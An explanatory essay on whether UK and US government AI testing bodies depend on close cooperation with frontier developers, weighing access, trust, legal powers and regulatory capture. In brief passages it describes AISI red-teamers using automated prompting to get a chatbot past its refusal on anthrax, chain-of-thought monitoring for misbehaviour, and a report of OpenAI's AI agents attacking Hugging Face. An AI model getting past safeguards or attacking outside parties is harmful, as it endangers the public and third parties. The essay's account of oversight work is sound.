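# Whether government AI safety work needs the close cooperation of AI developers

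## Government testing bodies and the forms of developer cooperation

Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies that test the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. The best known are the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. The European Union's AI Office also evaluates models, alongside its work as a regulator.

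None of these bodies builds such models. The companies that do, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mostly decide whether government testers get early access to a new model, how much access they get, and what help they receive. Some people in the field think this dependence is unavoidable, and that a government therefore has to work closely with the companies to do useful safety work. Others think a state could get what it needs by law, by running its own computers, or by choosing research that doesn't require a company's agreement. The disagreement is nearly as old as the bodies themselves. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) noted that the institutes had worked closely and productively with industry, and that this closeness might affect their impartiality.

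### Frontier models and who can run them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Governments at the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, used "frontier" for general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026, so testers have to start again with each new generation.

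A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, study its insides, or retrain it until it stops refusing requests. Most frontier developers keep the weights to themselves. Everyone else can use such a closed model only by sending text to the developer's computers and getting text back, on the developer's terms. Before release, outsiders don't have even that access, so a government tester can use the model only if the developer allows it or a law forces the developer to allow it. This is why people pay attention to pre-release access, meaning a tester's use of a model before customers or the public receive it.

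Access also varies in depth. With black-box access, a tester can send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access includes the weights.

Testing open-weight models needs nobody's permission, because their developers publish the weights. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, records that CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from China, in April 2026. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. But such testing can begin only after publication, when the developer can no longer recall the weights.

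### The three bodies

The UK government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its founding paper, the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and three jobs to that end: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing information among companies, governments and researchers.

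The government's original case for AISI assumed that the state and AI developers each had something the other lacked. Most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and no outsider could verify the results. Developers also had no common standard for their own safety research. The government argued that only a state could do national security testing, because the work draws on very sensitive knowledge.

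AISI is not a regulator, so a developer can release a model even after AISI reports problems with it. AISI also does not certify any system as safe and takes no responsibility for release decisions.

The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same month, November 2023, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The new remit made CAISI industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing. It was to reach voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of what the department called "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and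 chemical weapons. It was also to check foreign systems for hidden backdoors and defend American technology against foreign regulation that the department considers burdensome.

Although the tone changed, the core work of evaluating models for those security risks stayed much the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI cannot compel developers to do anything. As of May 2026, it also lacked permanent legal standing of its own. Some members of Congress had drafted bills to provide it, but none had passed.

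CAISI was renamed again after President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Mondaq, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*). It is now formally the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and NIST has kept its remit almost word for word. Its agreements with developers predate the change, and CAISI remains the more familiar name.

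Unlike the British AISI and the American CAISI, the EU AI Office is a regulator with legal powers over developers. It opened in early 2024, under the European Commission, to put the EU's AI Act into effect. Araujo and colleagues list its similarities to the two institutes: it has a unit for AI safety, treats the evaluation of general-purpose models as a core activity, and represents the EU in the same international network.

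### Forms of cooperation, from lightest to closest

Cooperation between AI developers and government testing bodies takes very different forms, which can be roughly ordered by how involved the developer is in the testing body's own work.

In the lightest form of cooperation, a developer lets testers use a model. In April 2026, AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. Testers can learn a good deal this way, but they see the model as the developer has chosen to present it.

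In a closer arrangement, developers also give testers technical information and versions of their models without safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters. If a model refuses to help a tester make a nerve agent, the tester still doesn't know how much help it could give a criminal who got past the safeguards. Developers therefore "frequently" supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This helps with elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do.

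Technical information also helps testers find holes in the safeguards themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI details of their safeguards and tools that they do not make public, as the institute reported in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. AISI's staff used them to look for vulnerabilities that the two companies could fix. Here the government is doing some of the developer's security work as well as its own assessment.

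Developers can also contribute computing power, or credits that let researchers use a model without paying. The available example is the Alignment Project, a fund AISI runs for research into making AI systems behave as people intend. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, among the fund's backers. The example is imperfect because a backer may have given money rather than computing time, and because the support goes to a research fund rather than to AISI's tests of the backers' own models.

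Government testing bodies also hire people who have worked at AI developers. Pawan Mudigonda, a research director at the AI Security Institute, was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, the institute's vice-chair, once led the governance team at OpenAI. In the United States, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic equity to become director of CAISI in April 2026, but held the post for only four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were uneasy about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in open dispute. Secondment, where a company lends an employee to the government for a time, would be a closer tie than hiring, since the person expects to return to the company.

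Government testing bodies and developers also do research together. In December 2025, AISI and Google DeepMind signed an agreement to share data and ideas and publish jointly, according to the institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. The first topics include AI's effect on the labour market and how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, for signs that it is not behaving as intended. The chain-of-thought work continues an earlier collaboration that included OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind (2025) also lists work on the social and emotional effects of AI systems. None of this is improper, but it means that AISI publishes papers with a company whose models it tests.

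The last form is membership of a government consortium with a say in research priorities. NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in 2023, and it grew to more than 280 organisations. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and the adoption of AI. Members sign a research agreement and contribute expertise, products, data or models. One of the six task groups, on evaluation methods, is to "identify and prioritize gaps, barriers and open questions" in the field, using input from a range of organisations, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. Another drafts standards, which then go into the private-sector process that finalises them.

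A consortium member may have far less day-to-day contact with government testers than a company that hands over an unreleased model. Membership still belongs among the closer forms of cooperation because members help decide what gets studied. Their influence is hard to judge. One company among 280 may have little say, and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments. NIST also limits members' public statements about the consortium to a set paragraph. NIST expected the consortium's work to resume in earnest in August 2026.

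### Arrangements in late 2026

Five developers have testing agreements with CAISI. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, and covered both joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks from the start. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, by which time it had renegotiated the two older ones to match the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware described the five developers as every major frontier lab in the country, but they do not include Meta.

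The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release and to do other research with the companies. They also provide for testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and an interagency task force of national security experts gives regular feedback. By the May announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the aims, and the company decides what to do about any problems the government finds.

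On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. It did not disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

CAISI was in some disorder by the autumn. Chris Fall, Burns's successor, resigned within a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A month later two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), critics of the move fear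 that findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others expect it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The same story's claim that CAISI no longer publishes its research is a little too broad, since NIST listed new CAISI guidance in November on how to prepare for incidents during training and evaluation. Public reporting on how particular AI systems perform does seem to have stopped, and members of Congress began asking about it in August.

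AISI's position looks steadier, at least formally. It has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models, as well as the research agreement with Google DeepMind. In May 2026 it added an agreement with Microsoft on testing and evaluation, which Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported alongside the American agreements. In November 2026 AISI was still advertising pre-release access to leading models and "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches. It also works with its American counterpart under a 2024 memorandum on joint testing and the exchange of information and staff.

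British access, like American access, depends on developers' consent. It dates from the Bletchley summit, where OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other firms agreed to a voluntary scheme for testing before release, as The Press and Journal reported. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* raises the possibility of a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI. Its terms are "voluntary, not legally binding", so it would give the government no legal means of holding OpenAI to the plan if the company lost interest.

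## The case that government testers need developers as willing partners

Neither AISI nor CAISI can make a developer hand over a model. Some people think this matters less than it seems to, because testers do their best work with a company's help and a power to force the company would add little, or even do harm. Ministers, officials and think tanks usually make this argument in pieces. Put together, it has five premises:

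1. Evidence about a model is most useful before the developer releases it.
2. At that point only the developer has the model, and only its staff know how they built it.
3. The state lacks the computing power and the people to reproduce either the model or the knowledge.
4. A company that the law forces to help will give less than a company that wants to help.
5. A government with no jurisdiction over a developer can't force it to do anything, so it has only goodwill to rely on.

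The conclusion is that government safety work requires the close cooperation of developers.

### What "requires" can mean

The claim that government testing "requires" developers' cooperation can mean three things of very different strength. The weakest is that testers need things only developers have, such as an unreleased model or an account of its safeguards. A stronger claim is that testers can't get those things without the developers' consent. The strongest is that testers need a close relationship with developers, with regular contact, joint research and some industry influence over what they study.

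A reader can accept the weakest claim without accepting the stronger ones. A medicines regulator needs trial data that only the manufacturer has, but it doesn't depend on the manufacturer's goodwill, because the company can't sell the drug without approval. A developer could also consent to testing without working closely with the testers, for example by giving them an account on its system for a month before each launch and having no other dealings with them.

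Even if the first three premises are all true, they show only that testers need what developers have. The premises about forced help and jurisdiction are meant to show that testers also need developers' consent. None of the premises shows a need for joint research or for giving developers a say in priorities, so that conclusion needs a separate argument.

Official statements tend not to distinguish between the three. In September 2026 a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic, to make models safer", according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The spokesperson cited AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release as an example. That test shows that OpenAI gave access, but not that the test needed close collaboration.

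### Testing before release

Matt Clifford, who represented the prime minister at the Bletchley summit, gave MPs an early version of the case a week later, in evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). He said OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then spent six months testing it, mostly with its own staff. Clifford thought this was responsible but didn't expect it to last. OpenAI had no significant competitor in chatbots at the time, but with its next model, he said, "the commercial pressure to release it early will be very large", since a model has no customers while it is being tested.

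He also made the government's argument that only a state knows enough to test for national security risks. On this account, a good test needs both the developer's model and the state's secrets.

Clifford has since joined the AI developer Anthropic, in what the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called a "global lobbying role" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister. She saw a clear conflict of interest in his plan to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funder. He gave his evidence to MPs almost three years before the letter, and the argument should be judged on its merits in any case.

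Early evidence is useful even though AISI can't stop a release, because the developer can still fix what the testers find and the government gets some time to prepare. If the developer plans to publish the weights, this is also the last chance to persuade it not to. Others don't always get much of a head start. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before release but published its findings two weeks after the model went on sale, although the prime minister saw them before they were published.

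British ministers also value early testing because Britain does little else to check models before release. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti put it to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, that Britain had nothing for AI like the prior approval it requires for medicines. Narayan replied that AI was more like the internet than like medicine, and that most regulators check compliance after release. He said that AISI covers the earlier stage and can "work very closely with large model developers internationally, but still assess them pre-release" (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The "but still" suggests that he saw some tension between working closely with developers and assessing them. His answer also means that developers can refuse the main British check on a model before release.

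### What the state cannot reproduce

Clifford told MPs that neither governments nor developers can say in advance what a new model will be able to do. Somebody has to test the model itself. The state's lack of computing power is therefore a less important premise than it first looks. The shortage is real. Clifford repeated a rumour that GPT-4 had cost about $60 million to train and expected its successors to cost ten to a hundred times as much, while AISI's whole annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. But even if the government could afford to train a model as good as Anthropic's, it would still need Anthropic's model to find out what that model could do.

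How much testers need from the developer depends on the test. Clifford's rule was that governments should, at a minimum, get a model in whatever form the public will get it. If the company will offer a chatbot, testers can use the chatbot. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), testers must be able to do that too, and if the developer will publish the weights, testers need the full model. Under this rule, the developer gives testers little that it won't soon give its customers, so it mostly contributes early access. Work on the safeguards themselves requires more, including the unpublished details that Anthropic and OpenAI have given AISI.

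The government also has information to protect. A specialist who probes a model for help with a biological attack may reveal, through the questions, what the state knows about such attacks. Clifford said that AISI's agreements with companies provided for "logging-free access", under which developers would not use the testers' inputs in any future version of a model. AISI presumably has to take the developers' word for much of this, which is one reason its defenders talk so much about trust.

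### Willing help and forced help

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) has the most developed version of the trust argument. The government was then drafting an AI bill, and the press reported that it would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. The institute, a London think tank, brought together people from industry, academia and civil society to say what the bill should contain. They wanted AISI to have a basis in statute, freedom to run its own work and limited political control, but they did not want it to become a regulator.

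Their reason was that companies and others respect AISI for its technical skill, much as they respect NIST in the United States or Britain's National Physical Laboratory, neither of which is a regulator. This respect supports a "collaborative and productive relationship with industry", and regulatory powers would undermine it.

The paper states this briefly, but an example can fill in the reasoning. Suppose a developer's engineers know of a weak spot in the filters that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. If they tell a friendly technical body, its staff may help them fix it, but telling a body that can fine the company or block the launch gives it evidence against their employer. The company's lawyers would probably step in, and the testers would get only what the law requires the company to share.

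Government testers might not know what was missing, either. The Tony Blair Institute says enforcement is difficult partly because governments know less than developers. It also wants Parliament to keep details such as the terms of model access out of primary legislation, because the technology changes too fast. A statute that listed everything testers needed in 2024 would have been out of date by 2026.

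This is plausible, but it is a prediction about how companies would behave. The Tony Blair Institute was also arguing about who should regulate, not whether anyone should. It supported binding duties on well-resourced developers and thought a new regulator might eventually be necessary. One of its models was the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on health and care data while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the enforcement powers. A government could copy that arrangement for AI, with one body to compel developers and another to test their models. The trust argument would then be a good reason to keep enforcement powers away from AISI, but not to make access depend on a developer's consent.

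Separating the two bodies might not preserve the trust, though. The Tony Blair Institute also wanted AISI to pass relevant information to regulators, partly to help them hold developers to their safety commitments. Once AISI shares what it learns, telling AISI something starts to look like telling the regulator. The paper proposes limiting sharing to defined purposes and protecting trade secrets. That addresses a company's fear of leaks to competitors, but not its fear of enforcement.

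### Goodwill where the law does not reach

The premise about jurisdiction applies mainly to Britain, which "is not home to any major AI developers", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.

 

In August 2026 Narayan told Reuters that Britain's early access to models was "really, really unique" and that only the United States had the same, according to ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. In October, after Washington lifted a restriction that had interrupted British access the month before, reporters asked Narayan how long the new arrangement would last. He answered that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about permanence, NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing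 Trump Policy* reported. If access is this rare and insecure, threatening the companies that grant it seems unwise.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, took a similar line in September 2026, when he wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. Anthropic had just launched its Mythos 5.1 model without letting AISI test it. De Zoete wrote that no organisation outside the United States had received the model, but that AISI was "in daily conversation with industry partners, including Anthropic", and had long-standing arrangements to test models from the major developers, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He presented the refusal as one episode in a relationship that otherwise worked, although daily conversation with Anthropic had not got AISI access to the model.

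The premise also understates the law's reach. Governments have jurisdiction over what companies sell in their countries, wherever the companies are based. Clifford described the Bletchley testing scheme as an agreement with companies that "operate in their jurisdictions", meaning those of the participating countries. One reason he gave for leaving China out was that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers in the West. Britain could make an early test a condition of selling a model in Britain, even if it would struggle to seize a model that sits on American computers and that nobody in Britain can yet buy. The developer would then have to choose between allowing the test and giving up British customers. Narayan himself told Reuters that the government would look at regulation to force testing if it came to seem the right mechanism, so he evidently thinks the law could be of some use here.

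The premise does not hold for the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and CAISI has no powers over them because Congress hasn't granted any. Americans who defend the voluntary system therefore have to argue that willing help is more valuable than compelled help.

### The case for a close relationship

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* contains an early argument for keeping safety researchers near developers. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, wrote it in July 2023, when Britain's taskforce was still in its exploratory phase. One of the four international bodies they considered was an "AI Safety Project", modelled on large scientific collaborations such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The project would bring leading researchers together, give them a lot of computing power, and get models through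 agreements with developers.

Ho and colleagues' first worry was that the project would pull safety research away from the companies at the frontier. Researchers who work close to development may understand the systems better, and the companies need safety experts of their own. Ho and colleagues called this problem "possible" and suggested that the project could offer company researchers dual appointments or advisory roles. They also thought the problem might shrink if safety work became a separate practice from research and development.

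They also expected developers to be reluctant to grant deep access, because outside researchers might copy a model's weights, imitate the model by collecting its outputs, or work out how to build another. Limits on membership and on who saw what could reduce the risk.

This paper hardly proves that government testers need close ties with industry. Ho and colleagues write on the same pages that the development of evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) "can proceed effectively with API access", the ordinary channel through which a customer's software sends prompts to a model. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, needs the weights, but they thought it might not need the newest models. So they expected fairly distant access to be enough for the work that takes up most of a testing body's time, though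 they were judging the models of 2023. Their point about proximity concerns where researchers work. It does not entitle companies to help choose what a public body studies, although dual appointments could gradually give them such influence.

Close cooperation is easier to justify when the aim is to change how developers work. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published its view of which technical practices frontier companies most urgently need and how it would develop them with industry. Someone designing a way to contain an AI agent during training has to know how companies run their training, and a company is more likely to use a design that its own engineers helped write. Measuring whether a finished model can plan a cyberattack doesn't require that kind of partnership.

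### What developers get out of it

Developers benefit mainly by learning about weaknesses in their safeguards while there is still time to fix them. Xander Davies leads AISI's red team, which attacks models to find these weaknesses. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express from May 2026, describes how his colleagues tested a chatbot that had refused to explain how to make anthrax. They used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it answered. The team passes its findings to the company. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Davies said.

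Government testing gives developers expert security work at public expense. Some of that work would be hard to buy, since the AI Security Institute (AISI) draws staff from the intelligence agencies as well as from academia and technology companies. AISI says its safeguards work is meant both to inform governments about risks and to help developers make their systems more secure.

Developers also gain credibility from government testing. Rishi Sunak, who set up the institute as prime minister, said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". A company that wants the public to believe its safety claims has reason to agree. When AISI reported on Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, six days after the company announced it, security experts widely cited the findings.

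Shared testing can also ease the commercial pressure that Clifford described. Nine companies joined the Bletchley scheme, and he hoped it would create a "common baseline". If every developer submits to a test, none loses ground by waiting for the results. A voluntary scheme can't guarantee this, since any company can decide not to wait.

Developers may also cooperate partly to give ministers less reason to legislate. If so, some of their goodwill comes from the possibility of compulsion, which is in tension with the idea that compulsion would destroy that goodwill.

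On this view, cooperation is stable even without a contract because both sides expect to keep working together. Developers keep producing models, and each new one needs testing. A company that shuts the testers out loses their next set of findings, while testers who leak a secret or surprise a company with an unfair report may lose access to its next model.

The bargain works best for flaws that a company can fix quickly. It works less well when a finding calls for three more months of work, because the developer pays for every month. The developer also doesn't depend on any particular government for free security work. Anthropic let American bodies test Mythos 5.1 but withheld the model from AISI. A third party can also prevent a test that both sides want, as the White House did in September when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British.

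### Where the rival positions disagree

Supporters of legal access powers can accept that testers need early access to things only developers have, but they deny that forced help is worth so much less than willing help, or that a country like Britain can rely only on goodwill. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took this position in November 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards. It wanted a new regulator that could require independent checks of safety claims and delay or prohibit a model's deployment. AISI would stay separate, as the Tony Blair Institute had asked, and supply technical evidence. The committee rejected the idea that access should depend on consent.

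Advocates of public computing power and better-paid government researchers dispute the premise that the state can't supply its own equipment and expertise. But more hardware wouldn't give a government access to a developer's closed model. Their more promising reply is that the state needs only enough equipment and skill to study the models it can get, with less help from developers' staff, and doesn't have to reproduce a frontier model.

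Others question the premise that the most useful evidence comes from models before release. If a government can learn as much about safety from published or older models, it can do that work without anyone's permission. Ho and colleagues lend this view some support when they remark that interpretability research may not need the latest models.

Critics who worry about regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees, could accept all five premises and still deny that needing a developer's consent justifies a close relationship with it. If AISI needs Anthropic's permission to test the next model, its staff have a reason to be lenient with this one, and working together every day makes that temptation harder to resist.

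## The case for independence from developers

Critics of AISI's dependence on developers claim that it changes what testers do, and separately that outsiders can't tell whether it has. A mild report might mean that the model is fairly safe or that the testers were being careful with a company they need. The second claim is easier to defend because it holds even if everyone at AISI is honest. Similarly, a judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case without anyone having to prove bias.

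### Access without guarantees

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that researches data and AI, has made versions of this case since 2024. Its article *Safety first?*, published about six months after the Bletchley summit, noted that government institutes were trying to understand AI safety mainly by testing models. Such tests examine what a general model like GPT-4 can do and mostly leave out the products that companies build from it, although the same model could be harmless in a translation app and risky in one that advises patients.

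The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 study, *Under the radar?*, found evaluations useful but not enough on their own, according to Say's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI* (2024). Because this criticism concerns the method, it would apply equally to a testing body with full legal access.

In its July 2026 report, the institute said AISI had built world-class technical capacity but still relied on voluntary cooperation and had no connection to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). This left a gap between identifying risks and preventing them, and the institute wanted a regulator with powers over access and release. A year earlier, it had asked ministers to bring AI into line with sectors such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, and to settle who decides what "safe AI" means, as MLex reported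 in *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

A right to test every model would solve AISI's access problem, but it wouldn't let AISI stop a company from releasing a model that AISI considered dangerous. A peer told the House of Lords that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before launch, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release (reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). The peer's summary doesn't make clear whether Anthropic fixed these weaknesses first, which affects how serious the incident was.

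The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion in November 2026. Its report, *Guardrails for growth*, says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, the disclosure of incidents, or "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

Developers told the committee they wouldn't release unsafe models. But they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law. The committee therefore listed the lack of independent verification and the lack of access as separate gaps. Suppose a company claims that its filters stop 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. A tester with ordinary access can look for requests that get through, but checking the 99% figure would require the company's data and its definition of a dangerous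 request.

The committee still wanted AISI to work with developers. It called the institute's work "invaluable", credited this to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wanted to protect both. But it objected to relying on cooperation alone. MPs also wanted ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

### How dependence could shape the work

A developer can influence a testing body without making any explicit demand, by deciding which models to offer it. In January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release, as it had received Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan declined to give a "running commentary" on models under test, citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page on a website that reproduces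 parliamentary questions. In October he named Google's Gemini 4 Argon as one of the models AISI was testing but didn't name all the others, The Indian Express reported. If AISI publishes nothing about a model, a reader can't tell whether it found nothing, found something it couldn't discuss, or never had the model.

The help developers offer also affects which questions testers ask. If a developer readily supplies a version without safeguards for cybersecurity tests, those tests will be quicker and better than tests that need access the developer is reluctant to give. Some safety questions concern the company rather than the model. Former employees of AI companies told the Commons committee about commercial pressure, and contracts and financial disincentives that discourage staff from raising concerns. These may matter as much for safety as anything in the weights, but testers can't study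 them with access to the model alone.

The launch date limits the work further. Testers who get a model ten days before release will run the automated tests they already have. They won't start a study that could take months, such as one on whether novices do better in a laboratory with the model's help. If they then report that they found no evidence of serious risk, the statement is true but is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

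An investigation of OpenAI shows how important it is to have enough time. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three researchers from two nonprofits investigated. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which the researchers said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A government team with six days would have had the same problem.

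A developer has good reasons to want to see a draft of the testers' report, since it might contain trade secrets or instructions for breaking the safeguards. Its staff will probably also object to some of the wording. Testers can contest every change, but they may prefer to save their arguments for more serious disagreements. After a few rounds of review, the wording could easily soften from "the safeguards failed" to "we identified opportunities to strengthen the safeguards".

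Joint research gives the testers more to lose. Baroness Lloyd told the Lords in February 2026 that the AI Security Institute's (AISI) partnership with Google DeepMind also brings it "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models, according to her answer on Parallel Parliament. An AISI researcher who wanted to study whether Google DeepMind keeps its safety promises might reasonably worry about losing both the access and the joint work. AISI also helps companies strengthen the safeguards that it later reports on, which is much like auditing one's own work, something accountants try to avoid.

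Other parts of government besides AISI also have something to lose. Narayan said in a March 2026 answer on Parallel Parliament that Anthropic is developing an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and that OpenAI works with the Ministry of Justice. The staff who move between AISI and the companies are another tie.

This account is plausible, and a sensible official might make each of the decisions it describes. But critics could give the same account of any public body that needs outside help, and it is very hard to refute because the influence it describes leaves no trace. Evidence about the terms on which developers grant access would help to test it.

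### The published terms

The British government has published its memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on GOV.UK. The agreements are broad, and the one with OpenAI also covers the use of AI in public services. Computing noted in *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government's OpenAI deal* that the OpenAI agreement contains no targets or metrics for judging its success. In the United States, NIST announced in 2024 that its institute planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with the British institute.

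These announcements describe what the two sides will do together but omit the terms that matter most for independence, such as whether a developer may read a report before publication, how long it has to respond, and who decides when it wants something removed. The logging-free access that Clifford described protects the government's secrets but does not affect its right to publish. Narayan answered in January that AISI aims to publish its results where possible, but did not say who decides what is possible.

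Terms of this kind can be public. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four private assessors, and one of them, Apollo Research, published its conditions in some detail. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes them. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

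Conversations with staff are more restricted. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected to this because employees "help you find your blind spots".

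OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to an Apollo announcement reported by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. This is less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

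Apollo's terms are far from ideal, but readers of its reports know roughly what OpenAI could keep out of them. Readers of a government evaluation should be able to know as much. A government has more secrets to protect than Apollo does, and some limits on outside access are legitimate. But *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the defence think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns should not hinder safety-critical evaluation. A government can also keep a company's secrets and still publish its rule for what counts as a secret.

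### What would count as capture

In February 2024, a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture in AI, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). It saw a race between developers of open and closed models, with each side wanting rules that favoured it. To guard against capture, the committee asked for stronger governance and transparency in the AI Safety Institute and its parent department, according to Burges Salmon's *Large language models and generative AI House of Lords report*.

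The idea of regulatory capture owes much to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. A state can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, restrict substitutes and fix prices. The few firms that gain have a lot at stake and can organise easily, while each of the many customers loses too little to bother opposing them. One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, which tended to be stricter where lorries competed most with the railways.

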